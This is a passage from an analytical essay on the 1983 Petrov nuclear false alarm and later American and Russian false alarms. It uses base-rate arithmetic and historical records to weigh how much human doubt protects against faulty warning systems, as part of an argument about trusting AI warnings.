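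Finally, replace the system with one that gives a false alarm only once in a million hours, and leave everything else unchanged.

| In ten million hours | One false alarm per 1,000 hours | One false alarm per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 90% |
| Real alarms showing five missiles | about 2 | about 2 |
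| False alarms showing five missiles | 5,000 | 5 |
| Chance that a five-missile alarm is real | about 0.04% | about 28% |

A better system makes doubt less reasonable. With the first system, an officer who rejects a five-missile alarm is almost certainly right. With the second, an officer who rejects the same alarm for the same reason would be dismissing a real attack more than a quarter of the time. If the reading showed nothing unusual, he should believe the alarm, and he would be wrong about one time in ten.

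The claim that people will doubt AI warnings less than Petrov doubted Oko doesn't have to assume that they are lazy or too easily impressed by technology. A careful officer who understood the arithmetic would also doubt an accurate system less, and would therefore accept some of its rare false alarms. But the better system produces a thousandth as many false alarms.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

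Nobody knows the real numbers. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of American warning systems, treats the probability of an attack as a degree of belief and warns that it may rest on very little evidence. No one can calculate the rate of nuclear attacks from past cases, because there has never been an attack of the kind these systems watch for. The invented rate of one in eleven years probably overstates the alarm's credibility.

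There is better information on how often warnings are false. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives American figures for 1977 to 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year on ambiguous missile indications, but no more than two a year of the more serious conferences to assess a possible threat. None of those indications was an attack. The invented rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or about nine a year, falls between the frequencies of the two kinds of conference.

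The base rate also rises in a crisis, and September 1983 was a tense month. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that collects declassified records, include a speech from Andropov's time at the KGB in which he described the agency's main objective from 1981 as not missing preparations for a nuclear strike. An organisation with that instruction will tend to accept warnings, because it fears missing an attack more than it fears a false alarm.

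Chatham House sees confirmation bias in the way this fear made the alarm more believable, which is only partly fair. If attacks are more likely in tense times, an alarm at such a time deserves more belief. The mistake is overestimating the danger in the first place. Chatham House also gives evidence of this. Reports from Operation RYaN, the KGB's intelligence programme on a possible American first strike, were often inflated and inaccurate, and they created demand for more reports.

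Podvig's 2003 article describes a firm belief in Soviet military doctrine that a "period of tensions", lasting hours or days, would come before any use of nuclear weapons. Relations with the United States were terrible on 26 September, but there was no direct confrontation that night that might have turned into war within hours. An officer who took the doctrine seriously therefore had some reason to think a surprise attack unlikely.

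Even if the tension made an attack ten times more likely, an alarm from the less accurate system in the example would be real only about 9 per cent of the time, and a five-missile alarm about 0.4 per cent, so there would still be strong reason to doubt either. With the more accurate system, the same change would raise the chance that a five-missile alarm is real from 28 to 79 per cent. The more accurate the system, the more political tension can affect whether its alarms are believable.

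Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, who found that the North American Aerospace Defense Command in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Agreement between any two was enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, general tension and a false alarm from one sensor could therefore have been treated as confirmation, even though tension can only make an attack more likely and can't show that anyone has launched a missile.

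### Changing the case

If the computer had reported 500 launches, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubt. Suppose 1 in 2 detected attacks produces a reading that large, but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms does. Even with the less accurate system, the chance of an attack would then be about 83 per cent, rather than 0.04 per cent. Petrov would still have known about the software faults, but that knowledge would have been much less useful.

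The chance of a real attack depends heavily on how often false alarms look like massive attacks. Reflections from a few clouds will produce a few false launches. A training tape can produce the appearance of a complete and realistic attack, as one did on American screens in 1979. If 1 in 50 false alarms showed 500 missiles, the chance of a real attack would be about 19 per cent. An officer therefore needs to know how a system tends to fail as well as how often.

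Ten years without a false alarm would justify more trust in a warning system, though less than one might expect. Ten years is about 88,000 hours. Assuming that the false-alarm rate is steady, such a record supports 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below roughly one in 29,000 hours, but it is too short to establish a rate of one in a million.

If false alarms actually occurred once in 88,000 hours, an alarm in the earlier example would be real about 45 per cent of the time, and a five-missile alarm about 3 per cent. An officer would therefore still have good reason to doubt a five-missile alarm after ten years without a false one. His doubt would probably feel less reasonable to him, because in ten years with no false alarms and no attacks, the siren would never have sounded for a launch, and he would have no experience of rejecting an alarm.

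Ten years of service would also have taken Oko through ten autumn equinoxes. If the sun had lined up badly during any of them, engineers could have found the flaw. A clean record over that period would have been stronger evidence of reliability because it would have covered conditions that can cause false alarms.

An officer who didn't know the warning system's faults was nearly on duty that night. Chatham House reports that Petrov was not originally scheduled to work and was covering for a sick colleague. Petrov believed that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, similarly argues that an officer who simply trusted the system might well have reported an attack.

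Nobody tested those colleagues, and Petrov's opinion of them may not be fair. They had presumably also learned to expect a massive American attack, so they could have used the five-missile argument too. But they may have lacked his sense of how often the computer went wrong. In the example, an officer who believed that Oko gave a false alarm once in a million hours would put the chance of a real five-missile attack at about 28 per cent. He would doubt the alarm, but he could hardly tell his commanders to ignore it. He might report an attack after reasoning as carefully as Petrov did, but from worse information.

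### Whether he reasoned well

Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but that does not show he reasoned well. An officer who rejected every alarm without looking at it would also have been right that night, and on every other night of the Cold War, but would have dismissed a warning of a real attack.

A better test is what would have changed his mind. Petrov's reasons imply that hundreds of launches from several bases would have done so, if matching radar tracks had appeared once there had been time for them. His doubt depended on features of the evidence, so different evidence would have weakened it, which isn't true of an officer who rejects every alarm.

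Petrov reasoned well by that standard, although not every reason he gave met it. The small number of missiles reported and his knowledge that the system was new and unfinished were enough to make a false alarm the better explanation. The empty radar screens provided no further evidence at the time. His suspicion of the perfect reliability rating may have drawn most on his expertise, but it is also the hardest of his reasons for outsiders to check.

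If anything, his estimate of 50-50 overstated the chance that the alarm was real. For half of the five-missile alarms from the less accurate system in the example to be real, attacks would have to begin about every day and a half. Real figures would differ, but it is hard to find plausible ones for Oko in 1983 that give even odds. Petrov seems to have set the computer's report against his own objections and given too little weight to how unlikely a nuclear attack was on any given night.

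No one can fully assess Petrov's reasoning, because his reasons come from interviews he gave years after he learned the alarm was false. People who know how an event turned out tend to remember the clues that pointed to that outcome. Petrov may have remembered the five missiles, which correctly suggested a false alarm, more clearly than the matching readings from other satellites.

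## What would have followed if the alarm had been passed on

Popular accounts that call Petrov the man who saved the world make three claims. The first, that he judged the alarm correctly, is true because no missiles arrived. The second, that his judgement stopped the alarm from going higher, is doubtful because the launch data probably reached at least one higher command post regardless of what he thought. Podvig goes further and believes that the computer's alarm went automatically all the way to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. The third, that the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if he had reported a real attack, is the hardest to test. The story depends on it, because Petrov prevented a war only if reporting a real attack would have caused one.

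### The officers above Petrov

Duty officers at three higher command posts, the last at the General Staff, would probably have assessed the alarm before the political leaders had to act on it. Senior commanders also had terminals that showed an apparent attack's size and targets, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, although this equipment may date from after 1983. Petrov's best reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, was therefore available to the people above him. They knew less than he did about the software, but Podvig reports that operators widely regarded the warning system as unreliable and that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. He thinks the higher posts would probably have recognised this alarm as false without Petrov's help.

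A malfunction in the mid-1970s gives some idea of how such officers behaved. About thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, received an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. That is encouraging, but one centre did follow a false order, and none of the officers had been warned that warheads would land within half an hour.

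Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defence crews mistook a South Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane. According to Chatham House, they were tracking the reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when the two aircraft crossed paths. Ground controllers tried to identify the aircraft by its number of engines, but both types had four. The fighter pilot behind it reported flashing lights, which should have raised doubts, but he still received the order to fire. Several people handled the report and none corrected the error. However, one pilot could carry out an order to fire at once, while a missile launch required more people and more steps.

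Petrov's response would have affected how closely the higher posts examined the alarm. If he had said nothing, they would have had the computer's alarm and their own doubts about it. Confirmation from him would have looked like a second opinion from the officer best placed to check, but it would have relied on the same satellites, so it would not have been independent.

### What a launch required

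Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm and the leaders had issued the preliminary command, that would not yet have been a launch order. According to the 2001 chapter, the leaders could order a launch and release the codes only after a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radars to detect and track the missiles, so a satellite report alone was not enough. In Podvig's 2025 account, the General Staff would normally have waited even longer, until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

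These accounts disagree about whether the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning policy, which would have allowed it to launch after radar confirmed an attack but before the warheads landed. The disagreement would be crucial if both satellites and radars had given a false alarm. In Petrov's case only the satellites did, so whether Soviet leaders would have acted on satellite warnings alone matters more here than whether they had such a policy.

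Soviet leaders would have had to decide quickly whether to launch. Chatham House puts the time available for checks at eight to fifteen minutes, and soon afterwards radars would have detected any real missiles. From then on, anyone who still wanted to launch would have had to explain why the radars showed nothing.

Podvig notes that the radar network did not cover approaches from the north and north-west, so a general who already believed in the attack might have blamed a gap in coverage for the empty screens. That could have prolonged the alarm, but the signal would still have lacked the detection it required.

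The supreme commander and the minister of defence could bypass this requirement by ordering the central command post to generate the signal by hand, according to the 2001 chapter. This allowed for a Soviet first strike, which would begin with no enemy attack to detect. Requiring both men made it harder for one leader to start a war alone, but it offered less protection if both believed the same false alarm. Soviet designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that standard did not cover a launch that the proper authorities ordered by mistake.

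Part of the dispute about Soviet practice comes from translation. Russian specialists distinguish a strike launched before any warhead lands (*vstrechnyy*), after the first warheads land but while the attack continues (*otvetno-vstrechnyy*), and after the attack is over (*otvetnyy*). Western writers have often translated the middle term as "launch on warning". The US Defense Department added to the confusion by using "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, while Russian experts usually used it to mean a launch after confirmed explosions.

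Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes from the 1960s, corrected this point in his copy of Podvig's book. He wrote that leaders could order even the middle kind of strike only after the first explosions on their own territory. His correction helps explain why Podvig later described Soviet policy differently. But Dvorkin (2015), a Russian specialist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists first strike, launch on warning and retaliation as the three types of strike that the Cold War produced. He was describing the confrontation between the superpowers, so his list shows that launch on warning was an option, but not that Soviet leaders would have chosen it in 1983.

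### The case for a narrow escape

In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) traces the danger to the fear of a decapitating strike. A government that waited for explosions might have lost the ability to retaliate. He writes that the Soviet Union responded with an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. He adds that both sides had so many doubts about retaliation that they came to prefer striking first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were still intact.

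Blair, a former American missile launch officer, applied this reasoning to Petrov's case. He argued that by 1983 the Soviet Union "as a system", not just Andropov or the KGB, expected an attack and was geared to retaliate very quickly. He considered the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. However, his account of launch on warning in *Mad Fiction* mentions both satellites and radars, so it does not clearly imply that the Soviet Union would have launched on a satellite report alone.

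Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB head of foreign counter-intelligence who knew Andropov well, worried more about the leader than the procedure. He called Andropov's distrust of American leaders profound. He said the danger was that the Soviet leadership would think, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first."

Some evidence supports this fear. A CIA history of the war scare claims that Soviet leaders were less interested in retaliation than in pre-emption, and wanted Operation RYaN to warn them early enough to attack the new American missile sites. In March 1983, four days after President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles, Andropov accused him of planning to start a nuclear war and win it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that concern about war reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and the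 General Staff that autumn. Some of the people who would have judged a confirmed alarm therefore feared an attack.

The most plausible route to war in 1983 would have bypassed the normal procedure. Petrov would have confirmed the attack to generals who already expected one. Andropov, afraid of losing his chance to respond, would have agreed with the minister of defence to generate the signal by hand. They would have launched before radar data could contradict the satellite warning.

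Nothing known about Soviet procedure rules this out, but Kalugin's argument does not fully fit the case, because pre-emption means striking before the enemy does, and this alarm indicated that the enemy had already launched. If the leaders had taken longer to plan a first strike, the absence of explosions would have exposed the mistake. The new missile sites in the CIA history were not yet a target either, because the first Pershing II missiles did not reach West Germany until later that year.

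Andropov's fear could also have made him cautious. In June 1983 he met the American envoy Averell Harriman and warned him four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. Harriman concluded that the worry was real. In September, that worry might have led Andropov to suspect an error in his own warning system, or to believe that the Americans had made the miscalculation he feared and launched an attack.

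A slower escalation was also possible. Soviet commanders might have responded to the alarm by sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their bases. The 2001 chapter warns that an adversary could interpret such steps as a sign of willingness to use nuclear weapons. The United States might then have raised its own alert level, giving Moscow real evidence of preparations for war. But most of this would have taken hours, and the alarm would have looked false within about thirty minutes.

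### The case against

Podvig considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely", partly because of Soviet procedure and partly because leaders had little motive to launch on a warning. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners rejected launch on warning in favour of retaliating after an attack. This did not require most of their missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed this had little to lose by waiting, especially when the alarm showed only five missiles. Podvig adds that they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, which they could have treated as an accident.

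Blair's point about decapitation is a serious objection, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order them to launch. Podvig answers that the preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The leaders could then guard against decapitation without launching anything. Blair describes the Soviet "dead hand" as a system that automated retaliation, while Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that it never operated automatically. Either way, a reliable backup would have reduced the pressure to launch early. It is less clear how much of this backup was ready in September 1983, so Blair's objection may be stronger for that year than for later ones.

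A broader survey also supports the view that the false alarm was not a narrow escape. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible and careful, and that the world was not repeatedly on the brink of disaster. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, instead concludes from the history of close calls that the world has been lucky.

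The absence of nuclear war cannot settle this disagreement. If each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had independently carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would still have been about 61 per cent. We would need to know how each episode might have developed, and we can learn little about that from its safe ending.

If prudence kept false alarms from turning into wars, as Tertrais argues, then officers like Petrov who questioned the alarms were part of the reason. This makes it less likely that Petrov alone prevented a war, but it supports the more general claim that human judgement is an important defence.

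### How much depends on the later checks

These positions imply different probabilities for the same chain of events. After Petrov confirmed the attack, four more things would have had to happen:

- A: The early-warning and air defence command posts accept the alarm.
- B: The General Staff accepts it and contacts the leaders.
- C: The leaders issue the preliminary command.
- D: The leaders order a launch before they recognise the alarm as false.

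The probability of a launch is then:

P(launch) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The word "given" matters because each factor is the chance of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. The General Staff might reject nine out of ten false alarms it assesses from scratch, yet accept nearly all those that two lower posts have already endorsed. The numbers below are invented to show how much this changes the result.

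| Step | Each level judges for itself | Higher levels defer | Higher levels defer, but normal practice requires radar or explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Warning posts accept | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| B: General Staff accepts | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| C: Preliminary command | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| D: Launch order | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a launch | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 25 | about 1 in 2,500 |

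Deference makes a launch about 400 times more likely in this example, even though the alarm passes through the same posts. Adding another post whose officers also accepted nine out of ten alarms from below would reduce the risk only from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 27. Requiring evidence that sunlight cannot imitate reduces the risk a hundredfold. The remaining 0.1 per cent allows for leaders who override the requirement.

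Blair's description of a nervous system geared to retaliate fits the second column best. Podvig would probably dispute the high acceptance rates, but the third column shows that his argument about explosions holds even if every officer defers. The higher posts were less independent than the first column implies. They all relied on the same satellite data and shared the same expectations about an American attack, so they could easily have made the same mistake without deferring to anyone.

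The evidence favours a view closer to the third column than the second. Published descriptions of Soviet procedure agree that a launch normally required more than a satellite alarm. The case for a narrow escape depends on leaders abandoning that procedure within minutes. Fear might have driven them to do so, and Blair and Kalugin give reasons to worry about this, but they don't show that it was likely.

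Petrov's decision could still have mattered a great deal. Suppose his report of a false alarm reduced the chance of a launch to almost nothing, and confirming the attack would have raised it to 1 in 2,500. War would have become much more likely, though still very unlikely. If that war would have killed 100 million people, the added risk would be equivalent, on average, to 40,000 deaths. The argument about AI depends only on this increase in risk. The claim that Petrov saved the world would require evidence that nearly every later safeguard would have failed.

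### What the records cannot settle

Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command posts were prepared to treat the alarm as a real attack. This is some reason to think they were not, but the Soviet record is so sparse that such evidence could have existed and never become public. No available document shows what officers at the General Staff saw that night, or what they thought of it before Petrov's assessment reached them.

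Published accounts of Soviet procedure are also less independent of one another than they look. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that there was almost no public information about the command system, and calls an earlier study by Blair the most complete description available. Blair and Podvig therefore reach opposite conclusions partly from the same small body of evidence, and where their accounts of the procedure agree, one may be repeating the other.

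Historians could answer some of these questions from Russian archives, which may hold the standing orders for 1983, the General Staff's log for 26 September, or the findings that Varennikov presented to Ustinov. These records might show whether the leaders were allowed to launch on satellite data alone, but not whether Andropov would have done so, because nobody asked him to decide. He died in February 1984, nine years before Votintsev made the episode public.

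## Who or what exposed other false alarms

The third step of the argument about AI is that human doubt is one of the main defences against false alarms in general. One good decision in 1983 can't establish that, so other false alarms are a better test. The American ones are especially useful because officials wrote memos within hours or days about what staff at the command posts saw and when, and the government has since declassified many of these memos.

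A false alarm can be exposed in three ways. Someone may judge that the report makes no sense, as Petrov did when the system showed only five missiles. A sensor that should detect a real attack may show nothing. A procedure may require officers to check the alarm before they act, whatever they think of it. Most cases involve more than one of these, so it helps to ask what people would have believed without each.

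### The moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that assesses such warnings, went to its highest level of alert in response, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway.

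A radar calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,000 km away arrives in less than 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar may have sent many more pulses. If its computer matches the moon's echo to one of these later pulses, the moon will appear to be within missile range.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York at the time, as Sweeney points out in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). His presence was strong evidence against the alarm, because a government planning a surprise attack would hardly have left its leader in the target country. It was also luck, because he was rarely in the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports only that the Americans quickly understood the alarm was false, so it is unclear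 who noticed first and how much the visit mattered.

### A falling rocket off Oregon

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom described the call that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo whose title refers to the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan. He recalled hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left.

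The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started an emergency call to Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Odom reports that the officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) identifies the object as an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote the report for the Senate Armed Services Committee after a series of false alarms.

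The duty officer's position was similar to Petrov's. Equipment had reported an attack with high confidence, and procedure required him to report the alarm to his superiors, but he waited. Unlike Petrov, he had another sensor that could already have detected the missile.

Odom adds that another radar had reported a "high confidence" track a few weeks earlier. It was accurately tracking a piece of falling space debris. The rating meant that an object was there but did not indicate whether it was a weapon.

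### A simulated war on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command centre in Maryland showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Petrov's best reason for doubt would not have helped here, because officers had trained to expect this kind of attack.

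Brown explained what happened in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The warning satellites and radars sent some of their data directly to several command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could see that the direct data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles detected none.

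The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone call that brings in more senior officers, and the participants rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the false data lasted three minutes and NORAD made its formal assessment eight minutes after the data first appeared. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different decisions, and either would have left most of an ICBM's half-hour flight time remaining.

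Meanwhile, officials had begun to act on the alarm. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him on board. Accounts differ on how the alarm affected the nuclear forces. Forden writes that the underground launch centres for Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning, while Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no one had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president. His statement and Forden's account could both be true if the missile crews received a warning but their alert status did not change. Kimball's account would still contradict Brown's.

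NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data passed into the live warning display. The popular version, in which someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, is a distortion, according to the Archive's 2012 account. The US Space Force describes a test that simulated a third world war and was supposed to use an offline backup system. Four months after the incident, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

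Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, describes the off-site test facility that NORAD later built.

### Random twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

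The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*, a June 1980 memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the fault almost minute by minute. On 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a backup command centre's screen briefly showed 9,000. The displays cleared before anyone could respond.

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, moments later, 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody saw any sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start their engines. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 ICBMs that it listed as having already landed.

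Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff, who gave three reasons for disbelieving the alert: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The last two are judgements about whether the report made sense, much like Petrov's. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

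The alarm nevertheless lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference unintentionally launched the Pacific Command's airborne command post, because its crew prepared for take-off whenever such a conference met. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

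NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because its data arrived by a different route. NORAD's staff could therefore reject the alarm easily, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Engineers then installed a program to recognise the error if it happened again. It did so on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, but the program did not identify it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and officers contained the alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

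SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After the June alarms, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with the data arriving directly from the sensors under most conditions, as officers had done on their own initiative in June. NORAD also removed the missile counts from its test messages and added automatic checks for transmission errors.

### The adviser on the telephone

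Such an alarm could look different to someone without a sensor display. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and then the Defense Department, recounts in his memoirs what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to call back with confirmation and to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

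The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the false warning of 2,200 missiles to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June is much more likely, because the November alarm came in the morning while the June one began at 2:26 a.m., and 2,200 looks like another of the strings of twos and zeros that the faulty chip produced.

If the story is accurate, officers in the command posts knew within three minutes that the alarm was probably false, while Brzezinski, the president's adviser, believed it for longer. The difference was probably due to the information they had rather than their character. The officers could see sensor readings on the same boards as the computer's figures, while Brzezinski had only what he heard on the telephone. He was right to wait for confirmation, but satellite and radar data changed his mind. The account is a second-hand memory published in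 1996, so its details about what he intended may be unreliable.

### A real rocket and a human error

On 25 January 1995, a research rocket lifted off from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a strike meant to blind their radar. Its path resembled that of a submarine-launched Trident missile. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear football", which connects the Russian president with his military advisers, for the first time.

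The rocket was real, so a second sensor that detected it would have confirmed the radar report. The Russians needed to know whether it was a weapon and whether more were coming. Forden writes that the rocket was heading away from Russia, which longer tracking would have revealed. He also infers that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because Russia's satellites still monitored the American missile fields around the clock. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, since such a display would have given Yeltsin good reason not to launch.

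According to Forden, somebody also sent the Russians notice of the launch beforehand, but it evidently did not reach or convince the people who raised the alarm. Chatham House concludes that states need to share information even when relations are friendly, as they were in 1995. That would help with research rockets, but Forden notes that Russia would never expect the United States to pass on data about its own attack.

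In the 2018 Hawaii false alarm, a person made the error and sensor data showed that there was no attack. One Saturday morning that January, phones and television broadcasts across the state warned of an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert by mistake, and residents waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones. The military could rule out an attack because its sensors had detected no missile, but this did not help people sheltering in their homes until someone told them. Human judgement can cause false alarms as well as catch them, and requiring a second person's approval would guard against this kind of mistake.

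### What did the correcting

| Case | What the system reported | What contradicted it | Who noticed | How long it took | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | Dozens of missiles | Khrushchev was in New York | Unclear | "Quickly" | Probably judgement |
| West Coast radar, October 1979 | One submarine-launched missile | No second radar track | Pentagon duty officer | A few minutes | Second sensor, plus judgement |
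| Simulated data, November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Officers at three command posts | Doubts within about a minute, rejection in six to eight | Independent sensors, compared in a required conference |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | 2 to 2,020 missiles | Sensors detected nothing and screens disagreed | Officers at all the command posts | Two to three minutes, though the alarm lasted 32 | Independent sensors, plus judgement |
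| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A possible submarine-launched missile | The rocket's path, and probably clear satellite data | Russian officers and leaders | Probably under ten minutes | Probably independent sensors |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | A missile heading for Hawaii | No sensor had detected one | Officials in Hawaii and the military | 38 minutes to a correction by phone | Sensor data, passed on slowly |

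In every case where we know who noticed the false alarm, it was a person. Most of them noticed because they could compare the alarm with something else. The clearest case is from November 1979. Even a thoughtful officer would have had little reason to reject the alarm from NORAD's display alone, but officers who also had satellite data doubted it within a minute. This supports a narrower version of the third step of the argument about AI, that human doubt is a strong defence when people have separate evidence to base it on.

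How much officers can learn by comparing data depends on where the error arises. In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered after the sensors had taken their readings. Officers could expose it by comparing NORAD's display with the readings it was supposed to summarise, without needing a different type of sensor. The same check would not have worked in 1983, because the false signal came from the satellite itself and the raw data would also have shown a bright spot over Montana.

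Real launches can also cause false alarms. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. Launches there were not unusual, but Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. As with the Norwegian rocket, every sensor in range could have been working perfectly, but officers still had to judge what the other side was doing, which satellites can only partly show.

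Procedures helped less consistently. The conferences made people with an alarm on their screens talk to people who could check it. But SAC's instructions sent crews to their bombers twice in a week because of a broken chip. In October 1979, an alarm caused by a piece of space junk would have reached the defence secretary if the duty officer had followed the rules strictly.

### Doubt as routine

American officers held warning conferences so often that doubting an alarm was part of an ordinary shift. There were three levels. A missile display conference brought the duty officers together to evaluate unusual data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference came next, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give the numbers:

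| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences took place about four times a day in 1979 and about 12 times a day in the first half of 1980. Some marked a change in how the sensors were set up, and others followed a heat source or other natural event that looked a little like a launch. Officers met to consider a possible threat to North America about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. The four threat assessment conferences, all described above, concerned the falling rocket body, the simulated attack, the Kuril launches and the chip.

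Hart and Goldwater say there were so many false reports because the satellites were kept sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Computer faults added a few more. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that these faults caused two or three false reports a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

These officers worked under very different conditions from Petrov's. They did not need his independence of mind to question an alarm, because the procedure was based on the assumption that most alarms would turn out to be nothing, and it required a discussion of each one. They also got plenty of practice with quick feedback, at least on the sensors' peculiarities.

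That experience can also make people careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. According to the US Department of Defense, Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one. Officers had correctly dismissed all 147 possible threats in those 18 months, but that record doesn't show whether they would have recognized a real attack.

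### The cases nobody can study

The surviving record contains only false alarms that ended well. If one had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians to write about it. The record may therefore make human doubt look more reliable than it is, but how much more depends on what would have happened if officers had believed a false alarm.

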